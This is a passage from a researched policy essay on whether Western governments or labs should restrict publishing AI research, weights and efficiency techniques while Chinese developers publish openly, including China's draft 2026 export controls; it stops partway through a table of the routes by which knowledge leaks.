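# Restricting AI research publication alone while rival states publish openly

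## What would be held back, and what is the case for doing it?

Publication restriction in artificial intelligence means any rule or practice, set by a laboratory or a government, that keeps research findings, code or model weights from the public. Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they are enough to run and modify it. For much of the field's recent history, researchers customarily published their work. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design used in today's language models, in a paper that anyone could read, and Google's competitors built products on it. The leading Western laboratories have since become more guarded, mainly for business reasons. Some writers on national security want them to go further, by choice or because their governments require it, and withhold model weights or methods that make AI cheaper to train and run,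 so that China does not benefit.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot and Z.ai publish competitive models and technical papers. A Western country or bloc that restricted publication would therefore be acting alone, at least for now, while others with comparable knowledge went on publishing. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) relays reports that Beijing may tighten controls on exports of its best models. A restriction would also depart from the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which supports open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) and calls for stronger enforcement of controls on computing hardware, according to the summary in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

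### What a laboratory can disclose

A laboratory could publish or withhold at least five things: an idea, a full training recipe, the code, the weights, and access to a running model. How useful each one is depends on the rival.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, point out that attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A rival who learns an idea knows where to look and that the search is worth the money, but must still run the experiments that make it work. Some ideas also become public as soon as a product ships. Once people could use a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, every competitor knew that one was possible, whatever its maker had published.

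A full training recipe covers much more: the architecture, the mix of data, the order of the training stages, the settings at each stage and sometimes what was tried and failed. It spares the rival most of the search. The recipe is useless without enough chips, data and skilled engineers, though a thief who lacked them could sell it to somebody better equipped. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate its value with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained the core of that method before its inventors described it in public would not have gained a model, but it could have improved every model it trained from then on.

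Code implements the method that a paper describes. A complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines, so a rival who has only the paper may spend months rebuilding the code and will make mistakes in doing so. However, code is harder to reuse elsewhere than an idea, because engineers write it for particular chips and a particular data centre.

A rival that obtains a model's weights can immediately run the model and adapt it to new purposes without doing any research, and can work out some of the methods behind it by studying its structure. The weights do not give it the next model, however. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that stealing the weights of GPT-4 without the recipe would do little for China, but that stealing the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself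 could wipe out the whole American lead.

Access to a running model, through an app or a paid programming interface, appears to disclose the least. The owner keeps the model file, can monitor how customers use the model and can cut them off. But customers can collect the model's answers and train their own model on them, a practice called distillation. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that distillation clearly gives Chinese developers a boost, but that several other factors matter at least as much and it would be a mistake to make policy as if Chinese advances rested on theft alone. For a time in 2026, the US government controlled the models themselves by requiring a licence to transfer Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

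A proposal to stop publishing methods is aimed at different recipients from a proposal to stop releasing weights. The leading Chinese laboratories have data centres and very good engineers, so they can do a great deal with published recipes and code. A small group with a few dozen chips can do little with a recipe, so nearly all of its benefit comes from released weights.

### Efficiency techniques and the compute multiplier

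The dispute centres on efficiency techniques, which reach the same AI performance with less computing power, memory or data. One example is mixture-of-experts. An ordinary language model runs every token (a word or part of a word) through the whole network. In a mixture-of-experts model, the designers split the largest part of each layer into separate blocks, called experts, and add a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. If a layer has 16 experts of equal size and the router picks two, the layer stores the weights of all 16 but uses only two for each token, so that part of the network does an eighth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all.

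The saving is hard to engineer. All 16 blocks still have to sit in memory, the router must learn to spread the load across them, and the chips have to pass words to one another, so a poor implementation can lose much of the saving in arithmetic to communication. The idea had been public for years when DeepSeek used it in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The following month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek had made genuine innovations, pushing the method further than anyone before and finding better ways to manage the key-value cache, the memory in which a model stores its intermediate results for earlier words. These innovations are far more in the recipe and the code than in the idea.

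Researchers compare such techniques by their compute multiplier, which is how many times as much computing power one would need to match a result without the technique. In Amodei's example, a model that solves 40% of a set of coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and a technique with a multiplier of 2 cuts that cost to $5 million. He writes that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes find one of about 2, and very occasionally find one of about 10.

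If a technique saves a fraction s of the training compute, its multiplier is 1/(1 − s). A technique that saves 40% has a multiplier of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A laboratory that uses it can do with 60,000 chips what would otherwise take 100,000.

One can convert a multiplier into the time the field as a whole takes to become that much more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a multiplier m is worth 12 × ln(m)/ln(g) months. With m = 1.67 and g = 3, that is 12 × 0.511/1.099, or about 5.6 months. This is how far behind a laboratory is without the technique. How long it stays behind depends on when it finds the technique, or something as good, for itself.

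The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed 231 language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or fallen by a factor of 2.8 a year. Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary widely. Anson Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and estimated a rate of around tenfold a year across all stages of training. His 80% interval was 2 to 50, and he said his guess might change from day to day. At tenfold a year, the 40% saving is worth 2.7 months, less than half the earlier figure.

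Other estimates range from 1.6× to about 60× a year. Hans Gundlach, who studies the sources of AI progress, gets the lower figure in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* because he holds the data and the size of the model fixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI, gets the higher one in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That essay measures how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell as new models came out. Its overall figure depends partly on weights chosen by judgement.

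| Source of the yearly rate | Rate | Worth of a 40% saving (1.67×) | Worth of a tenfold technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 13 months | 59 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2.8× | 5.9 months | 27 months |
| Amodei's guess, January 2025 | 4× | 4.4 months | 20 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2.7 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60× | 1.5 months | 7 months |

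Faster efficiency gains make a whole year of unpublished work more valuable but any single paper less valuable. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a laboratory that kept everything it learned in twelve months to itself would have the equivalent of ten times the chips. Withholding one paper on a 40% saving would set a rival back by less than three months. If this supports any restriction, it supports withholding a whole body of research, with little reason to withhold only the occasional sensitive paper.

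Ho suspects that much of the measured yearly gain comes from better training data and from distillation. In DistilBERT, an early demonstration of distillation, the smaller model kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A rival can get gains like these by buying data and querying other people's models, without reading any papers.

The gain from a technique can also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one small training budget, and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. Most of the progress it measured came from the switch to transformers and from a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which have been public for years. The experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the frontier, as Ho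 notes, but if the pattern holds there, the biggest gains have already been published, and a new technique whose benefit also grows with scale would help a laboratory with many chips more than one with few.

All of this concerns training, but running a model for users also takes chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms make running a model about three times as efficient each year. It bases this on the prices of open models, after adjusting for the falling cost of hardware. Gains like these would let a country short of chips serve more people and programs with the chips it has.

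### Why some want restriction

The argument for restricting publication starts from export controls on chips. The United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and it added further controls in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how these controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain, and how Chinese firms turned to compute-efficient models and better software.

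Supporters of restriction argue that every published efficiency technique gives Chinese laboratories back part of what the export controls took away. Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that the controls cost American investors hundreds of billions of dollars and raised the price of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold, while American laboratories were leaking techniques worth the same factor of three. That comparison is plausible, since two techniques that each cut compute use by 40% would together reduce it by a factor of 2.8 if their savings multiply. He expected that on the way to human-level AI, well-guarded secrets would be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute.

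Both sides can use a published technique, though. If an American laboratory has ten times the chips of a Chinese one and both adopt the 1.67 technique, the ratio between them is still ten to one. If only the American laboratory has it, the ratio becomes almost seventeen to one for as long as the secret holds. Publication therefore leaves the relative lead unchanged, but the Chinese laboratory reaches any fixed level of capability sooner. Someone who worries about a particular threshold, such as a model that can do AI research unaided, has more reason to restrict publication than someone who mainly wants to stay ahead.

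Amodei accepts the premise about chips but calls for tighter export controls, not fewer papers. He argued that companies spend any efficiency gain on smarter models at the same huge budgets, so the number of chips decides the outcome, and that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of them. American chip policy has since loosened in one respect. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that a January 2026 rule moved exports of H200-class and weaker chips to eligible users in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In compute terms, a sale that enlarges a Chinese laboratory's stock of chips by two-thirds helps it as much as publishing the 40% technique, so a government that licensed the sale while forbidding the publication would undermine its own policy.

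DeepSeek is the usual example. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 and its successor R1 came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with an order of magnitude less compute, thanks at least partly to algorithmic innovations. They also note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for the final training run excludes earlier research, and that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Amodei judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older, and its cost to be roughly in line with the ordinary trend. Either way, better methods made limited hardware go further. Neither account shows how much those methods owed to Western papers, which is the part a publication restriction could affect.

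Supporters also argue that a lead allows time for safety, because a developer that is far ahead can stop to test a model, or delay training the next one, without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. The table gives an idea of how much secrecy the longer lead would require. If methods improve tenfold a year, a twelve-month lead from methods alone requires a developer to keep secret, all at the same time, techniques that together provide a tenfold gain.

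Extra time only improves safety if the leader uses it for safety work. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, researchers at MIRI, take leaks as seriously as Aschenbrenner does but reject the race he wanted the United States to win. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they write that open models and published training techniques will clearly help other nations catch up. In the same passage, they call racing for a unilateral advantage highly dangerous because they expect whoever builds superhuman AI first, American or Chinese, to lose control of it.

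The simplest argument is that publication cannot be undone. A laboratory can release a withheld paper later, but nobody can recall a paper that thousands have read or model weights that thousands have copied. When it is unclear how dangerous a method is, waiting keeps both options open. Barnett and Scher list what could be done to contain an algorithmic secret after its release among their open research questions. The argument is weaker for a country acting alone, because the option to wait lasts only until someone else publishes the same thing. The country will then have borne the disadvantages of silence without keeping the secret.

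Aschenbrenner's argument for government involvement is that laboratories face a tragedy of the commons. Security that slows a laboratory by 10% hurts it against its American competitors, so no laboratory adopts it alone, though the country would be better off if all of them did. He was writing more about vetting staff, sealing off projects and keeping out spies than about journals and conferences. But limits on publication depend on such security, because withholding a paper achieves little if outsiders can learn its contents at a party in San Francisco.

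By 2026 the most careful advocates of limits on AI research wanted them as part of an international agreement. Barnett and Scher had already written that governments and developers may need to restrict what can be published, "especially high-risk algorithmic secrets", chiefly to keep such information from malicious actors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that controlling compute alone is not enough, because AI progress also comes from data and algorithms. The agreement Scher has in mind would include inspections, and the United States would stop the restricted research too. Even if groups at the frontier neither published nor leaked their work, he expects that secrecy alone would delay forbidden projects at first but give no lasting assurance, because outsiders could still learn from the open-source community, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

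Others in the American debate want AI laboratories protected but say little about research papers. An essay in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that developers of potentially superintelligent systems should count as strategic national assets, and that transparency rules would not be enough; its author had previously written at length about the harms of government secrecy. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026) asks the government to help companies detect and resist distillation. The RAND study takes no position on which insights should be protected, and describes whether to spread or control them as highly contested.

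### What Western laboratories already keep to themselves

A government that restricted publication today would be adding to limits that some companies have already set for themselves. Feber's *Google to increase secrecy with AI advancements* summarizes a 2023 Washington Post report that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had reversed the company's usual order, so that Google would turn a discovery into a product before publishing the paper. A year later Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. He overstated it, since papers kept coming, but he was right that the laboratories were becoming less open.

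The best-documented case is Google DeepMind. In early April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that the laboratory had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy for its AI papers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which reproduces the opening of the story from Ars Technica, reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release, and that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers for general use now. Some papers never got permission, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

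What DeepMind held back shows that its motive was commercial. Three former researchers told the newspaper that the company was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that it also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A security reviewer would have agreed with withholding the innovations, since a technique that helps OpenAI also helps DeepSeek. It is hard to see how withholding the other two kinds of research served the national interest. A former researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said that the company had come to care more about products and less about "getting research results out for the general public good".

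Google was also slower to describe its models. At an international summit in 2024, it promised to report publicly on capabilities and risks. But when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it did not publish a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page card three weeks later, and British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

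Companies thus already withhold, for commercial reasons, much of what supporters of restriction care about most, the efficiency techniques of the richest laboratories. A government rule would add research that there is no commercial reason to hide: university papers, the methods and weights of firms that compete by being open, and the work that large laboratories still release for their reputation. It could also turn delays into prohibitions, which may be the larger change. Rivals can still read DeepMind's paper after a six-month embargo, although at Ho's rate of tenfold a year the field will have become about three times as efficient by then.

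## How openly do Chinese laboratories publish, and will they go on?

While Google was lengthening its embargoes, several leading Chinese developers were publishing more, usually releasing a model's weights with a detailed technical report. The practice took hold after the first American chip controls in late 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT a month later. Chinese laboratories rushed to build their own language models, and open-weight models quickly became central to the effort, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues.

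### What they release and what they keep

The open releases of 2026 include some very large models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights. The journalist 荣 reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) that DeepSeek put all of them on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and resell the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max each exceed 2 trillion parameters, and both have open versions. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 excited Silicon Valley because it came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

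Other Chinese models are closed. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but its weights are private. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each offer both closed and open models. Even open-weight releases leave out the training data. Their technical reports describe the architecture and the main stages of training, but omit the exact data mix and most of the failed experiments.

The Chinese reports disclose most about efficiency techniques. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes several, including DeepSeek Sparse Attention. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every token before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's method adds a small scorer, which needs little compute, to pick out the earlier tokens most likely to matter, and the model runs full attention only on those.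 If it picked 2,000 tokens out of 100,000, the full comparison for the next token would shrink fiftyfold, although the scorer would still have to process all 100,000. Z.ai has since adopted the method for its own models, so a published technique passed from one Chinese laboratory to a direct competitor. A Western publication restriction would be meant to prevent this kind of transfer.

Moonshot instead used hybrid linear attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas ordinary attention keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so the linear layer's computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The summary loses detail, so the designers keep ordinary attention in some layers. If three layers in four were linear, the key-value cache for a long text would take up roughly a quarter of the usual memory. Chan reports that Moonshot's design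 can handle texts of up to a million tokens with dramatically less computation and memory.

Chinese laboratories have also worked hard on quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters fills 3.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight but 0.8 terabytes at four bits, so it needs about a quarter as many chips to hold it. Alibaba has used four-bit formats aggressively for Qwen, and Moonshot built Kimi-K2-Thinking to run in one from the start. However, some researchers have found that very low precision makes models worse. American laboratories and chipmakers are working on the same problem, but Chan thinks efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

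### What Western developers take from China

Western companies use the models widely. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, Chan told the committee, and a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups build on Chinese open models. Chinese models have also overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face.

In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Wang Jin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in research papers and patents. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers for the names of five model families and found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese models at broadly similar rates. Researchers at American companies mention them too. US patents, however, almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. Jin and colleagues attribute this to legal review and political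 caution, and suspect that American companies use Chinese models more than their patents disclose. Timing may also explain part of the gap, because the US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after filing. Most applications written after DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025 would therefore have become public only from the middle of 2026.

Western developers' use of Chinese methods is harder to establish than their use of Chinese models. The clearest case is group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek researchers described in 2024. An older standard method trains a second network to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computation by dropping that network. Instead, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Hugging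 Face, an American company, includes the method in its open-source training library. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the designs of their flagship models private, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use sparse attention of DeepSeek's kind, but nothing prevents the companies from using it. An American laboratory that publishes nothing can still use everything that DeepSeek publishes, so it loses less by staying silent as long as Chinese laboratories keep publishing.

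### Why they publish

The commercial motive for releasing models openly is adoption. Developers who can download a good model free have little reason to wait for a sales contract, and a foreign company that builds on Qwen may later buy Alibaba's cloud services. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that Chinese start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received how an open release can help them find investors and recruit talent. Cheap, capable open models also undercut the high prices American companies depend on, which may please officials who resent the chip controls.

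Scarce chips strengthen the case for releasing weights. A laboratory with limited hardware struggles to serve millions of users while it trains its next model. If it releases the weights, users can run the model on their own chips. Chan illustrates the gap in resources by comparing Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone.

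Companies that release their models openly also benefit from free research by outside developers. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese models with 1,792 versions that outside developers had adapted from them. In every size class, the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests. Their advantage was largest for small models and narrowed as models grew, so a company that releases a model with 2 trillion parameters should expect less help of this kind.

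The Chinese government encourages this openness. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and datasets, and a 2025 government policy called for a thriving open-source ecosystem. In the policy documents that Jin and colleagues read, officials link openness to wider participation, common technical standards and independence from foreign technology. Huawei had already shown how openness could support independence when it developed an open operating system that other Chinese firms could build on, after American restrictions cut it off from parts of Google's Android system.

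Some of these motives may fade, and Chinese laboratories could become less open for business reasons even without an order from Beijing. Closed American models earn far more direct revenue. 荣 reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round has grown to 100 billion yuan and that Moonshot plans to list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. Shareholders could push either company towards the commercial secrecy that Google adopted. More chips would also make it easier for Chinese laboratories to serve customers themselves, and Chan expects Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026.

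### Did American controls make China more open?

If American restrictions pushed China towards openness, more restrictions might push it further. Jin and colleagues looked for evidence on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to use or change it, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022, and the tighter rules of October 2023 and December 2024. The baseline was the week before each event.

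Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per language-model project in the series the researchers associate with China, and by 0.012 in the series they associate with the United States. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. The researchers made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models, to separate a specific interest in AI from a general rise in activity.

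These figures show an association, but the method cannot establish a cause. Jin and colleagues labelled each fork "China" or "US" by the hour at which it happened, not by the developer's address or the project's origin. They counted hours up to 17 as Chinese and later hours as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the researchers kept those times, the "Chinese" series includes the whole European working day and the morning on the American east coast. It also covers 18 of the 24 hours, so it probably starts from a higher number of forks, and an equal percentage rise in both series would look larger in the Chinese one. That alone is unlikely to produce a twelvefold difference, but it makes the comparison between the two countries less reliable.

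Other events fell within the same weeks. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 less than a month after the December 2024 controls, and such a release would lead Chinese developers to copy language-model code regardless of US policy. Comparing with unrelated projects does not remove this problem, because a new language model raises interest specifically in language models. With only four policy events, one such coincidence can considerably affect the result.

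The study also reports that Chinese research shifted towards efficiency after the 2022 controls. The researchers compared raw counts of Chinese and American contributions to papers on subjects such as compression and cheaper training. Chinese AI research was growing faster overall, so the difference would have widened even if Chinese researchers had kept the same mix of topics. It is still plausible that the controls caused a shift, since people who are short of chips have an obvious reason to study how to use fewer. Forks show what developers copy, but not why DeepSeek or Alibaba chose to publish, and they give no basis for predicting how either would respond to a Western publication restriction.

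### Mixed signals from Beijing

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster, who co-wrote *Beyond DeepSeek*, thinks some observers read too much into the line when they took it as a promise that open releases would continue. Openness was one of four views Xi offered on the development of AI, and right after it he demanded risk awareness, security and controllability. He closed by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. The phrase about open source also predates today's language models, as it comes from a 2017 government plan.

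Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that officials were discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Its three unnamed sources said the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of them said the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The sources did not know whether or when any limits would take effect, and two said the limits might apply only to future models.

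In May a group of Chinese legal experts suggested how China could limit the open release of AI. According to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, basic open-source tools would require a simple filing and more advanced technology a security review. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models private or restrict them to domestic use.

American actions influenced the timing. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the Chinese discussions mirror the temporary American controls on Anthropic's models in June. Two of the Reuters sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model, could exploit weaknesses in Chinese software.

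Beijing was also worried about companies leaving. Manus, a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. China's planning agency ordered the deal undone in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. 荣 sees the affair as an important push towards formal export controls on AI. A government with that concern can stop foreigners from buying technology outright and still let laboratories publish.

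### What the October draft would control

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that China bans or restricts from export (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026, known in English as Announcement No. 48). Twenty-three of them concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Exporters may not send a banned technology abroad, and they need a licence for a restricted one.

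The core technology of a large model would become restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The computing threshold is probably the least likely of these to cover an efficient Chinese model. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, even though the model could have more than 2 trillion parameters in total. The ranking condition has no fixed value, so it covers any Chinese model in the current top ten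 however much models improve, provided the ministries can agree on a ranking.

The draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would restrict exports of advanced agent technology, such as systems that can coordinate 60 or more agents, and prohibit exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence or other highly sensitive uses.

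The entries on computing clusters come closest to the efficiency techniques at issue in the West. For clusters of 10,000 or more processors, 荣 lists methods for keeping a training run going when machines fail, scheduling communication between chips and combining different kinds of chip. These methods are parts of a full training recipe and help determine how much useful work a laboratory gets from its hardware.

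The exemptions, however, protect most current forms of openness. The announcement excludes technology that is already public through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. In its answers to journalists, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM, the commerce ministry, promises an automatic licence for new open-source releases of AI technology, with export possible practically as soon as the developer reports it. The business magazine Caixin put the same two points in the summary line of its report, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The table shows how the draft would treat the main ways of sharing a model.

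| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves weights or papers online that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Releases the weights of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's systems | Licence required |
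| Exports a model trained on core data | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has fewer than 2 trillion parameters but ranks in the world's top ten, so it meets one of the conditions. Because DeepSeek has already released the weights, 荣 expects no real restriction on it, and expects the same for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exemption for public technology does not cover it.

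The rules are less clear for new papers. The ministry's answers cover papers that are already public and new open-source releases, but not papers that disclose a restricted method for the first time. A broad reading of "open source" would include such papers, but under a narrow one a Chinese laboratory might be free to release a model's weights yet need permission to explain how it trained the model. For efficiency techniques, the uncertainty about papers matters more than the rules on weights.

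The ministry gives security as its main reason. It wants to keep tools such as AI-generated malicious code from hostile groups, and says it also wants to encourage open source and international cooperation. Associated Press' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) notes that the proposal came as China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety, including on a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents.

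### Where the rules stand

A temporary rule took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or pass control of it to a foreign owner. They must name the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected price.

DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, have completed this registration and gone on to release technology as open source and license it overseas, according to 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. 玉渊谭天 is a social-media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, and it published the post on 22 October, less than a week after the announcement. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). If the account is right, at least two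 major developers met the temporary rule without being held up. But registration mainly gives the ministry information, and a quick registration in October does not guarantee a quick licence under the final rules.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and it is unclear whether the ministries have issued a final catalogue since comments closed. The previous revision took about six months from draft to final version. The Ministry of Commerce published its draft on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates the final version to July. At the same pace, the AI entries would become final in the spring of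 2027.

Observers disagree about whether this openness will last, and some wrote before the draft appeared. Webster argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and security. He wrote that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights whenever it likes, so it evidently did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

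After the reports of the July talks, Trivium China, a consultancy, concluded that Beijing was moving to restrict how widely its open models could spread. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, written before any rule existed, argued that Chinese open models were not about to disappear, but that users should stop assuming every future model would be open.

玉渊谭天 makes the official case that openness will last. It argues that testing a model for dangers takes far fewer chips than training one, so open weights allow many more institutions to check for risks. It also reports that, after consulting companies and research institutes, officials adjusted the technical limits during drafting to keep up with the industry. As a state-linked account, it has a reason to reassure foreign customers, but the automatic licence supports its case, because officials who wanted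 to end open releases would be unlikely to have written one into the rules.

The draft settles part of what Webster left open. Beijing has chosen to let laboratories publish for now, but it is building a licensing system that would let it refuse permission later. The automatic licence for open-source releases implies that the ministry regards them as exports, so it could tighten the terms for a particularly dangerous model without designing a new system. A Western government that restricted publication this winter would still be acting alone. If Beijing later blocked the release of its strongest new models, the weights and papers that Chinese laboratories have already released would remain in circulation.

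## How long would a withheld technique stay out of a rival's hands?

A Western laboratory that withholds a technique keeps its advantage only until a rival gets the technique another way. The rival might learn it from a paper by somebody else, in China or elsewhere. There are at least five other ways, and a ban on publication leaves most of them open.

### The routes

Researchers in different laboratories read the same earlier papers and use the same kinds of chips, so they often try the same things. A rival may discover a withheld technique independently or find another that works well enough. DeepSeek's sparse attention and Moonshot's hybrid linear attention both reduce the computation needed to process long texts, and a laboratory that lacked one could use the other.

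People who change employers take what they remember with them, including which experiments failed. Most of the public evidence on this route is about where people trained. According to an essay from the policy centre CEPA, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, interned at Google Brain and Meta, and turned down a job at Apple to return to Beijing. His career shows how American training reaches a Chinese laboratory, but it is not evidence that he took any secrets with him. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek earned both his degrees in China and reportedly made a point of hiring researchers who had trained in China.

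Thieves can take documents and code that nobody could memorise. In a March 2024 indictment, American prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he secretly worked with Chinese companies.

Competitors can also find hints about a withheld technique in a product's speed and price, how long it takes to answer, and the form of its answers. They can use distillation to copy some of the product's abilities without the method, so the advantage a technique gave can shrink even while the technique stays secret.

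| Route | What reaches the rival | Does a Western publication restriction close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | The technique or a substitute | No, though the rival loses some hints from Western papers |
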